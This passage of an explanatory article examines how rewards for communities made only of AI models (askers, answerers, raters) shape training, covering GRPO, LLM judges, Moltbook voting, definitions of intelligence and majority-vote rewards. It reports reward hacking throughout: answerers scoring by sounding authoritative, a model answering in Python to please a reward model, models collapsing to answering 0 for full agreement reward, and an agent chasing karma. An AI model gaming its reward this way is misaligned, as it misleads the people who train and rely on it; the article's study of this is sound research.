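# Rewarding intelligence in communities made up only of AI models

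## How a community of AI models would work, and why its reward is a problem

An AI-only community is a group of AI models that ask one another questions, answer them and rate the answers, usually without a person taking part. The members are large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it. Researchers are interested in these communities mainly as a way of training models. If the ratings were good enough, developers could use them to improve the models without paying people to write questions or mark answers. Getting good enough ratings is hard because training moves a model towards whatever earns a high score (the reward), and where nobody checks most of the work, the score has to come from the models themselves or from some cheap outside source.

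Forums of this kind already exist, but they aren't used to train the models. On Moltbook, a social network laid out like Reddit, software agents that run on language models post, comment and vote. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents, and according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), no human users take part in the exchanges. But Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found "no reward, no token, no functional motive" for participation. In a community built for training, the ratings would act as a reward and change the models.

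### Five models and two questions

A community might have five models, A to E. A is the asker, B, C and D are the answerers, and E is the rater, which scores questions and answers out of ten. A rater is an LLM judge (any language model that scores another model's output) that belongs to the community. One model can have more than one role. In *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models without human labels, a pool of models rotates through the roles of teacher, student and judge. In *Multi-Agent Evolve*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to fill all three roles.

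A posts two questions. One asks how many times the hour and minute hands of a clock overlap in 24 hours. The hands meet every 12/11 hours, so the answer is 22, and anyone can check it. The tempting wrong answer is 24, which would be right if the hands met once an hour. The other question asks why the Roman Republic fell. Some answers are plainly better than others, but there is no answer key.

E's ratings in the table are invented. The rewards follow Chen and colleagues' rule, with the ratings divided by ten. An answerer earns half its reward from the rating and half from putting the answer between the required tags. An asker's reward is the average of three scores: the rating of the question, its difficulty (one minus the average rating of the answers) and correct formatting. The rater earns its whole reward by writing its score in the right format.

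| Member | Clock question | Reward | Rome question | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (asker) | question rated 9 | 0.73 | question rated 7 | 0.70 |
| B (answerer) | "22", rated 3 | 0.65 | short and accurate, rated 5 | 0.75 |
| C (answerer) | "24", rated 9 | 0.95 | long and confident, with a made-up quotation, rated 8 | 0.90 |
| D (answerer) | "24", rated 9 | 0.95 | short, names a single cause, rated 5 | 0.75 |
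| E (rater) | scores in the right format | 1.00 | scores in the right format | 1.00 |

B gave the only right answer to the clock question and received the lowest reward. E marked that answer down and still received the maximum, because the rule rewards a rater for giving a legible score, whether or not the score is right. An answer key would immediately expose the mistake on the clock question. A historian would probably catch the quotation C made up for the Rome question, but no historian reads the answers.

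Chen and colleagues nevertheless used this rule to raise the average score of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, from 55.33 to 58.51 on standard tests that have right answers. They started from 16 questions that the model had generated itself and gave it no answer key. So a rater can be wrong on particular questions and still steer training toward better answers on average, at least for a small model over a few hundred training steps.

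### How a reward changes a model

Reinforcement learning uses rewards to change the model. It treats the model being trained as a policy, which is a probability distribution over outputs. For example, B might answer the clock question with "22" a quarter of the time and "24" the rest of the time, and training shifts those proportions.

A common way to do this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The policy produces a group of answers to the same question, and a reward function scores each one. The method then computes an advantage for every answer:

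Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the reward of answer i, m is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. An update to the model's parameters makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. An older method, PPO, estimates the expected reward with a second network, typically about as large as the policy; GRPO saves that expense by using the group average. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 answers, and Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used groups of 16.

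Suppose B produces only four answers, "22", "24", "24" and "24". An answer key gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, so m is 0.25 and s is 0.43. The advantage is +1.73 for "22" and −0.58 for each "24". After the update, B writes "22" more often.

If E supplies the rewards instead, giving 0.3 to "22" and 0.9 to each "24", the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.26. The advantage is then −1.73 for "22" and +0.58 for each "24". These advantages are the same as before with the signs reversed, so B unlearns the right answer as fast as it would otherwise have learned it.

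In a group with one "22" and three "24"s, dividing by s cancels out the size of the gap between the two ratings. If E had given 0.60 to "22" and 0.61 to "24", the advantages would have been exactly the same. A slight but consistent preference in a rater's scores can therefore affect training as much as a strong one.

If all four answers are "24", all four rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the optimization signal fades. This happens even if a perfect answer key determines the rewards. The reward can only select among sampled answers, so the policy must already produce an answer at least occasionally for the reward to reinforce it.

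GRPO also includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty slows drift in a bad direction but can't identify which direction is bad.

### Why developers want such communities

Reinforcement learning on language models has worked well where someone supplies both the questions and a reliable way to mark the answers. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, call the resulting limit a supervision bottleneck. Human marking is expensive, and reliable marks become harder to get as models reach or pass human expertise in a field. Chen and colleagues argue that to pass human level in general domains, models will likely need training signals beyond what humans can curate.

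Questions from people are in short supply, as are marks. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out that the number and difficulty of the questions people ask limit what a model can learn from them. In a community, the asker would supply questions and the rater would supply marks, for the cost of computing.

A human grader weaker than the model can still be useful, because people can sometimes check a proof they could not have found. And even where humans can no longer grade the work, it doesn't follow that models can grade it well. If B and E are copies of one model, for example, E knows no more about clocks than B does.

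Developers' larger hopes are for open-ended communities, which have no fixed list of tasks and no answer key. Many existing systems are only partly open-ended. In *CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), models propose, criticise and score solutions in a format inspired by sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow, but the questions come from existing datasets. The most open-ended communities are the "free-formed collectives" described in *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation* (Lai, Potter and colleagues, 2024). Their members have no assigned roles or objectives and choose their own partners and topics.

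Lai and colleagues put ten agents, all running the same model, into a simulated cocktail party of 30 rounds. The agents increasingly talked to the same few partners, and the content of the closest pairs' conversations grew less like everyone else's. One party of ten agents is weak evidence about large communities. But if topics drift like this, a reward for an open-ended community must work for questions that nobody foresaw when designing it, and checks written in advance for clock puzzles will help little.

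### Where the reward comes from

A closed loop is training in which every reward comes from the models being trained. The five-model example is a closed loop if all five models, including E, learn from E's ratings. A closed loop differs from two established kinds of training that use much the same algorithms.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people typically compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers use those predictions as the reward for training the policy. The reward model can be wrong, but it imitates human judgement, and developers can collect more of that. In training with automatic verifiers, a program marks each answer by rule, such as by comparing a number with the answer key or running code against test cases. Guo and colleagues trained a model with rewards of this kind, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American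 mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training another language model, DeepSeek-V3, with rules for questions that have definite results and a reward model for questions that don't, such as creative writing. Under this approach, rules would score answers to the clock question, and a reward model would score answers to the Rome question.

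Real systems don't fit neatly into these categories. To train a reward model for helpfulness, Guo and colleagues curated 66,000 pairs of answers and had DeepSeek-V3, rather than a person, choose the better answer in each pair. They asked it four times per pair, shuffled the order of the answers and kept only the pairs with a clear difference. This was not quite a closed loop, because the judge was a finished model that didn't change while the new one trained. In a closed loop, an error in E's ratings changes the answerers and may change E as well, and no outside rating ever contradicts it.

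### Three demands on a reward

Any reward for an AI-only community has to track quality, be hard to game, and keep working as the models improve.

A reward tracks quality when better answers earn more. The votes on Moltbook show how far a community can be from this. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. On a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, a post's upvotes correlated with its length at 0.063 and with the presence of a link at 0.018. The correlation with the number of comments was higher, at 0.317, which they attributed to visibility, since posts with early upvotes appear higher in the feed and collect more upvotes and comments. Length and links are crude measures of quality, so these figures cannot prove that good posts went unrewarded. Another explanation for the missing votes is that the checklist agents carried out every half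 hour told them to read and comment, but for a long time did not include voting. Better instructions might produce more votes, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

A reward that tracks quality today may stop doing so once a model trains on it. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure, and it requires no intent. GRPO makes high-scoring answers more probable, including any that score highly because of a flaw in the scoring. In one experiment, Kuba and colleagues trained a model against a publicly available reward model and found that it answered most queries in Python code, even when code clearly did not help. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they saw signs that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

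Each role in the community gives a model a different way to earn reward without doing its job well. An answerer like C can gain by sounding authoritative. An asker whose reward depends only on difficulty can gain by posing questions that nobody can solve. Chen and colleagues countered this risk by having the judge rate the questions as well. A rater rewarded for format can earn its reward without reading the answers.

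A reward must keep working as the models improve, even if no model ever finds a loophole. Better models give answers that are harder to judge, and their errors become subtler. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that an old reward model may stop being sufficient as the policy improves, and explores continuing to train the reward model on the policy's newer answers, mixed with 10% of older data. This requires a source of correct marks for the new answers. A compiler, as He and colleagues observe, needs no such updating because it checks a sophisticated program as reliably as a simple one.

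In a closed loop, the rater can improve along with the answerers. Multi-Agent Evolve uses one set of parameters for all three roles, so the model can in principle use what it learns as an answerer when it acts as a rater. Mistakes carry over just as easily. When He and colleagues rewarded a small model for matching the majority of its own answers, the reward kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall, a state researchers call collapse.

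## What a grade of intelligence would have to measure

A reward should track quality, but so far "quality" has meant only a right answer about clock hands or a historian's approval of an answer about Rome. An open-ended community needs a standard that also covers questions nobody has thought of yet. Researchers have proposed several definitions of intelligence that might work, but they would give the same model very different grades.

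Three imagined examples show the differences. The persuader gets most questions wrong but writes so fluently that other members like its answers. The jargon group is a few models that talk mostly to one another, in abbreviations built from earlier ones. They haven't become better at anything else. The loner is right almost every time but explains its answers in a notation no other member can follow.

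### Success across many environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turn the phrase into a sum over every environment μ in a set E:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations and rewards. An environment μ responds to each action with an observation and a reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.

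One of Legg and Hutter's environments is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. If the coins are fair, always guessing "one" wins half the time. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it on a chosen reference computer. Every extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to specify has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. Some weighting like this is needed because nobody can average evenly over infinitely many environments.

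Legg and Hutter justify this one by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people would continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a longer formula also fits these numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

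The formula gives Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, a low score because chess is a single environment with a small weight. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, since it gets a little reward in almost every environment.

Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because finding K(μ) would require running every shorter program and checking that none of them specifies μ. Some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable", which means that more computing can bring an estimate closer, but no finite calculation can establish the exact value.

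The choice of reference computer causes a deeper problem. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that for any policy a computer can carry out, some choice of reference computer brings its score as close to the maximum as one likes. That choice gives a very large weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. A community whose rater always marks down departures from the persuader's style is a small version of that environment.

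*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that even with an ordinary reference computer, the score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, though almost all environments are more complex than that. A community could still borrow the general idea of testing members on many different tasks and averaging the results. But someone has to choose the tasks and weights, because the mathematics doesn't determine them.

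### Efficiency in learning something new

François Chollet objects to grading skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argues that developers can buy almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Chollet would measure how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. The formula, in slightly simplified notation, is an average over the tasks T in a chosen scope:

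I = average of [ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E)]

- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value placed on solving it.
- C is a curriculum, meaning a course of training that brings the system to that level, and p(C) is its probability. The sum runs over all such curricula.
- GD is the generalisation difficulty, from 0 to 1. It is the share of the shortest solution that remains to be found, given the system's starting state and the simplest program that does perfectly on the training examples.
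- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contained at the start.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information the system received during training, measured against the length of the solution.

Suppose two models reach the same skill on a task with a GD of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.4 units of experience and the second needs 1.0. The first scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1 and the second scores 0.6/(0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5, even though their answers are identical. A model that had memorised the clock answer would score zero on that question, because it would have nothing left to work out.

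These shares are all ratios of shortest-program lengths, so, like Legg and Hutter's K, they cannot be calculated exactly. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, uses a practical substitute called *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a test made up of small games on a grid of coloured cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score on each level is based on a human baseline number of moves divided by the number the system makes, with the result squared. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) explains, a system that needs twice as many moves therefore gets 25% of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The scoring does not penalise reasoning between moves.

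The two earlier versions of the test show how a community could beat a grade like this. The foundation describes a simple method for beating them, in which a model repeatedly generates similar puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning. It believes leading models' training has included something like this, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model that used the test's colour code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it.

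An asker and a group of answerers would be well suited to producing such practice material. The practice would raise scores on a fixed test, but under Chollet's formula it would count as experience and lower the grade. An efficiency grade therefore needs new tasks that the members could not have written themselves and a record of what each member trained on.

Critics doubt that efficiency is all there is to intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficiency as one manifestation of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, and notes that their designers keep substantial control over the tasks.

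Chollet concedes much of this, calling the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective" and recommending tasks that matter to people. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that didn't depend on human concerns, but Leike and Hutter's proof shows that this scale also depends on somebody's choice of reference computer.

### Standing among peers

A rating system avoids the need to define a good answer. It only needs a winner for each pair of answers. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives every player a rating r and predicts the chance that player i beats player j:

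p = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

After each contest, player i's new rating is rᵢ + η(S − p), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the step size η is usually 16 or 32.

Suppose the persuader is rated 1600 and the loner 1500, and a rater prefers the loner's answer. The formula gave the loner a 36% chance of winning. With a step of 32, the loner gains 32 × (1 − 0.36) = 20.5 points and the persuader loses the same number. If the persuader had won, it would have taken only 11.5 points from the loner.

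The Bradley–Terry model uses the same curve but fits all the results at once. Each player has a strength β, and the chance that i beats j is 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)). The fitted strengths are the ones that make the observed results most probable. One unit of β is worth about 174 Elo points.

Both methods assume that players can be ranked in a single order from best to worst. Any such ranking of rock, paper and scissors would put one of them above something that beats it, because rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) point out in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* that all three receive the same Elo rating. The formula therefore predicts a 50% chance of winning for each side in every pairing, even though each result is certain.

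Cycles can also be milder. Suppose raters prefer B's answers to C's 70% of the time, C's to D's 70% of the time, and D's to B's 70% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that Elo ratings can reproduce such results only if the logarithms of the odds around every circle of three add up to zero. Here they add up to 3 × ln(0.7/0.3), or about 2.5, so Elo ratings can't reproduce these results.

Cycles occur in real contests. Balduzzi and colleagues compared two versions of the Go program AlphaGo with another program, Zen. The first version of AlphaGo beat the second 70% of the time, the second beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the first 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. An extended system with two extra numbers per player predicted all three correctly, but a single ranking can't represent those extra numbers.

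Copies can also distort the ratings, which matters in a community where models are easy to copy. If two identical copies of C join and every member faces every other, B now wins 60% of its contests on average and D wins 40%. B ends up about 57 Elo points above C, and D about 57 below, although no member's answers have changed.

Language models sometimes judge in circles, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older models compare answers from three systems at a time. GPT-4-Turbo produced cycles on 4% to 8% of the instructions, depending on the systems, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%. When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions, they found no outright cycle among 20 systems.

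A single ranking can be a fair approximation if there are enough comparisons. A more serious weakness is that the formula takes no account of how the winner was chosen. In chess the rules determine who won, but in the community a rater picks the winner, so the ratings record how often raters preferred a member's answers.

### Popularity

Counting votes takes even less work. Members upvote what they like, and the total is the score. Moltbook, the agent forum that opened on 27 January 2026, is an example of this kind of scoring where models do most of the voting.

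The agents almost never downvote. De Marzo and colleagues found that downvotes made up 0.31% of 13.5 million votes. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that 99.1% of posts in the forum's first 40 days received no downvotes, whereas downvotes typically make up 10–20% of votes on Reddit. With so few downvotes, a post that readers thought was wrong and a post that nobody read both end up with a score near zero.

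Upvotes also grow more slowly than comments. De Marzo and colleagues found that average upvotes rise roughly as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a post with twice as many comments has about 1.7 times as many upvotes. On Reddit, it would have about twice as many.

The data don't support the explanation that arguments attract replies but not approval, because the exponent was slightly lower in threads where agreement outweighed disagreement (0.754) than in contentious ones (0.788). De Marzo and colleagues also ruled out hidden downvotes, the author's fame and upvotes that stop arriving before comments do, but they leave the cause open. Whatever the reason, a designer can't treat comments as a substitute for approval. Comments are also easy to fake. Spam bots had flooded 0.8% of posts, and those posts held about half of all the comments that De Marzo and colleagues stored.

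The studies don't establish that votes track quality, because none of the measures they compare with votes shows whether a post was right. Votes correlate only weakly with length and links. De Marzo and colleagues found a stronger correlation with the author's karma, the forum's running tally of approval. Its rank correlation with a post's upvotes was 0.48, against 0.32 for the number of comments. But karma comes partly from upvotes, so some of that correlation is circular. The rest could mean either that good authors keep writing good posts or that voters follow reputation. Karma can also be a strange guide, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the account with the most, about 235,000 points, had written only four posts.

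People also shaped much of the activity. De Marzo and colleagues cite an investigation by the security firm Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million registered accounts, an average of 88 each. In De Marzo and colleagues' own data, only about 12% of the registered accounts ever posted or commented. The platform could not verify that an agent was acting on its own.

*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces a set of instructions that told agents to find three posts that interested them, upvote whatever they "genuinely find interesting" and follow any agent they had upvoted several times. An upvote under such instructions reflects the model's taste, but a person decided that the model would upvote posts at all.

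*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* describes a forum with no human users in the exchanges, which is compatible with this. De Marzo and colleagues think the volume of posts and replies makes it implausible that people controlled them individually. It is unknown how much people directed the agents less directly, through instructions and goals.

None of these studies shows that Moltbook votes are used as a training reward, so the forum is evidence about what votes measure before anyone trains on them. Some agents may already pursue the score for its own sake. One of the best-connected accounts listed in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes itself as "speedrunning Moltbook karma", or collecting it as fast as possible.

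### Novelty that an observer can learn from

A community might also aim to keep producing new ideas. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products both novel and learnable. The products can be papers, programs or strategies in a game. The observer sees them in order and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting product T after seeing the first t products. The two conditions are:

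- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a student who follows another laboratory's papers. To use invented numbers, the student's errors in predicting the third, fourth and fifth papers might be 4, 5 and 6 after reading one paper, and 3, 4 and 5 after reading two. Later papers are harder to predict, but reading more papers always reduces the errors.

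Random noise fails the test. A television that shows only static soon stops being novel, because the observer learns to expect static and then has nothing more to learn. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary new channels keeps surprising the observer, but it isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

The verdict depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse can't learn anything from the designs, an engineering student can, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new in them.

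Other definitions of novelty leave the observer out. In *Language Games as the Pathway to Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Wen, Wan and Zhang (2025) measure how far the data selected for training shift from one round to the next, and look for an average shift above some threshold. This measure doesn't distinguish discovery from drift, so the jargon group could meet the threshold just by changing its abbreviations often enough. Wen and colleagues would also reward qualities such as logical coherence, so the shift isn't their only safeguard.

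Hughes and colleagues' definition is better because it requires somebody to learn from the new material, but it doesn't require the material to be true. An invented world whose history grew richer while staying consistent could be novel and learnable indefinitely. The definition also doesn't guarantee that a system explores everything important. For example, researchers have found strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn that defeat Go programs modelled on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

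### The three members, graded

The table applies each grade to the three members. For standing and popularity, it assumes that the members themselves judge and vote.

| Grade | Persuader | Jargon group | Loner | Needed from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success across environments | low | no change | high | tasks with their own rewards |
| Learning efficiency | low | no change, unless the tasks include learning codes | depends on how much training it needed | unseen tasks and training records |
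| Standing among peers | high | uncertain | low | nothing |
| Popularity | high | limited mainly to the group's own votes | close to zero | nothing |
| Learnable novelty | high if its errors keep developing | high for insiders, low for others | low for anyone who can't follow | an independent observer |

The persuader does best on the two grades that use nothing from outside the community. The Elo formula doesn't cause this, since it would rank the loner first if an answer key decided each contest. The persuader would also do well on some outside tasks, because Legg and Hutter's set E includes environments in which the reward comes from convincing a listener.

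The jargon group's standing is uncertain because ratings can only rank members whose answers raters have compared, directly or through other members. If raters compare the group's answers only with one another, the results can rank members within the group but not relative to the loner.

Learnable novelty is the only one of the five whose definition includes an observer, and Hughes and colleagues allow a system to observe itself. They call such an observer a "proxy observer" when its feedback improves the system, because it is then no longer outside the system. AlphaGo learned in this way by playing against itself, but the rules of Go still determined who won.

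The jargon group has no equivalent of those rules. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix its measure of error in advance, without knowledge of the system it will judge. A rater that trains on the group's messages can break this condition, because what it rates as interesting may change along with the jargon. A rater that doesn't train on them would at least keep a constant standard, and it would soon rate the messages as unintelligible.

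But it would report the same about the loner. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about Go, that an average player eventually can't learn from a superhuman program because its style is too unusual. An outside observer can therefore help the loner only if it can follow the work.

This limitation doesn't apply to tasks with results that anyone can check. A grader can check the loner's answer of "22" to the clock question against an answer key, whatever notation the loner used to reach it. The Rome question has no such result. The loner's explanation is the answer, so a grader would have to learn to read it before grading it.

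## Rewarding agreement, and how it reinforces errors

On a question like the one about the clock, agreement is the easiest reward to compute. A program counts the answers and rewards every model that gave the most common one. In the five-model example, B answered "22" while C and D answered "24", so an agreement reward would go to C and D, although B was right. Researchers still use this reward because the majority answer is often more accurate than the answers of individual models.

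### The case for counting votes

The argument goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose an odd number N of voters choose between a right answer and a wrong one. Each voter is right with probability p, and one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The chance of a correct majority is

P = Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N−k), summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to N

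where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of N. With five voters who are each right 60% of the time, exactly three are right in 34.6% of votes, four in 25.9% and all five in 7.8%, so the majority is right 68% of the time. With 101 such voters the figure is about 98%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same formula to language models, with several solutions to one problem in place of the voters.

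The same arithmetic lowers accuracy by just as much when each voter is wrong more often than right. If each of the five is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. With 101 such voters, the majority is right only about 2% of the time.

Several answers from one model to one question are independent, as Condorcet's theorem requires, because each is a fresh draw from the same distribution. But the chance that an answer is right varies from question to question. A model might be right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 30% of the time on the other half, where its wrong answers are all the same. Its average accuracy is 60%. A majority vote of five answers is right 99% of the time on the first half and 16% on the second, so voting lowers the average to 58%.

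When there are many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If B answered "22" 40% of the time and spread its other answers over a dozen numbers, "22" would win nearly every large vote. The right answer tends to win a large vote only when it is the model's most likely answer. Adding votes from other models helps if they make different mistakes, but models often make the same ones.

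### Training on the majority

In April 2025, *TTRL* used the vote as a reward. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the test questions themselves, without seeing their answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each question, and a program takes the most common final answer as the label. Training then uses 32 of the solutions, with a reward of 1 for those whose final answer matches the label and 0 for the rest.

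The early gains were large. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites the result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, on the 500 problems of the MATH-500 test. The accuracy of the model's majority answer from 64 votes rose from 66.4% before training to 85.2% after it. The trained model's single answers were also more accurate on average than the majority answer had been before training.

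*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) applied the same idea over many rounds, taking new labels from the latest version of the model each time. Its argument for why this should work requires the majority answer to be more accurate than a single answer in every round. Successful training removes this advantage, because once the model gives the same answer every time, the majority answer is exactly as accurate as any single answer.

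The reward also needs answers that a program can match. He and colleagues note that mathematics suits voting because its answers have a clear format, while many general tasks lack suitable criteria. Two good essays on the fall of the Roman Republic, for example, will almost never match word for word. Some methods group answers by meaning instead, but they need a way to decide which essays mean the same thing.

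### The error loop

In *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, Ding (2026) worked out how a majority reward changes a model's answers to a single question. Suppose "22" and "24" are the only possible answers and p is the probability of "22". Training changes p through its logit, z = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 0.5 and rises with p. The model samples three answers, and each answer that matches the majority earns a reward of 1. Under REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning, a rewarded "22" raises z by 1 − p and a rewarded "24" lowers it by p.

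Take any one of the three samples. With probability p it is "22", and it then earns the reward unless both of the others are "24", which happens with probability (1 − p)². With probability 1 − p it is "24", and it then earns the reward unless both of the others are "22". The average update is therefore

F = p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)²] − p(1 − p)[1 − p²] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

At p = 0.6 this gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048, and at p = 0.4 it gives −0.048. With a learning rate of 1, one average update would move a model from 60% to 61.1%, or from 40% to 38.9%. The updates grow until the more common answer reaches a probability of 79%, then shrink towards zero as the samples become unanimous.

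The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right. B, which gives "22" a quarter of the time, would therefore drift towards always answering "24". GRPO doesn't change this, because with three samples its average update is F multiplied by √2. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for any number of possible answers: a majority reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is correct.

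Taking more samples removes only some of the errors in the labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes errors due to chance in a small sample from errors that occur because the most likely answer is wrong. If each sample has a 60% chance of being correct, a vote of three goes wrong 35% of the time, and a larger vote would fix most of those cases. If that chance is 40% and the most likely answer is wrong, a larger vote makes a wrong label more likely.

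### Why wrong votes can still help

If training only moved the model's answers to each question towards the initial majority answer for that question, it could do no better than make those majority answers unanimous. The model in the MATH-500 experiment did much better than that, so training on some questions must have improved its answers to others.

Wilson and colleagues attribute this to how updates combine. A model has one set of parameters, and each update adds together the changes from a batch of questions. At practical batch sizes, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, so a wrong label does little damage by itself.

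To measure the combined effect, the researchers used the same samples to compare the update from majority labels with the update from correct answers. In all five models they tested, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the two average updates pointed in the same direction within the margin of error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from majority labels still pushed the model towards the right answer on 82% of them.

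Rewarding agreement works only if the errors point in different directions and cancel out. When Wilson and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of the correct rewards, the direction of the update stayed the same. In theory, reversing a share ε of the rewards multiplies the average update by 1 − 2ε, so at 30% the update keeps 40% of its size. But when they chose which rewards to reverse by a common rule based on solution length, reversing the same share destroyed the update's direction.

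Training on correct answers still produced more accurate majorities in the end. Wilson and colleagues expect majority labels to fail where errors are shared, as with widely held misconceptions. If a model answers as though the hands of a clock meet once an hour, it may make related mistakes on many clock questions, and those mistakes would accumulate.

### One answer for every question

With longer training, the gains often reverse. He et al. tested several rewards that come from a model's own outputs, including agreement and confidence. In every case accuracy rose and then fell, and the timing depended more on the model's initial knowledge than on the details of the method.

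In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general-purpose model, on science questions with a majority reward. Its accuracy improved for a time, then collapsed after 500 steps. By step 846 the model was giving 0 as its final answer to every question, and it received the full reward because all of its samples agreed.

Rahman and colleagues print two of these solutions. One question asks for a sugar solution of a given concentration made with 100 grams of water. The model correctly calculates 68.4 grams of sucrose in its working but gives 0 as its final answer. The other question asks for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model writes the right formula but again answers 0. In their experiments, majority voting helped only models specialised in mathematics.

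The drift on a single question doesn't explain this. It would lead the models to settle on whatever answer to the sugar question was most common, and there is no reason for them to settle on the same number for a question about a wheel.

Another clue that training questions affect one another is that the number of questions matters. Ding cites a finding by He and colleagues that training was stable with up to 128 questions, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. The small sets avoided collapse even when all of the model's initial preferences were wrong.

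### How a shared push grows

Ding's explanation is that the questions share parameters. In the simplest version of the theory, question i has the logit

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that question alone and v is common to all of them. The shared part could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number, and λ measures how strongly it affects each question. With N questions and a learning rate of η, the average change in each logit is

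(η/N) · F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · (average of F over all questions)

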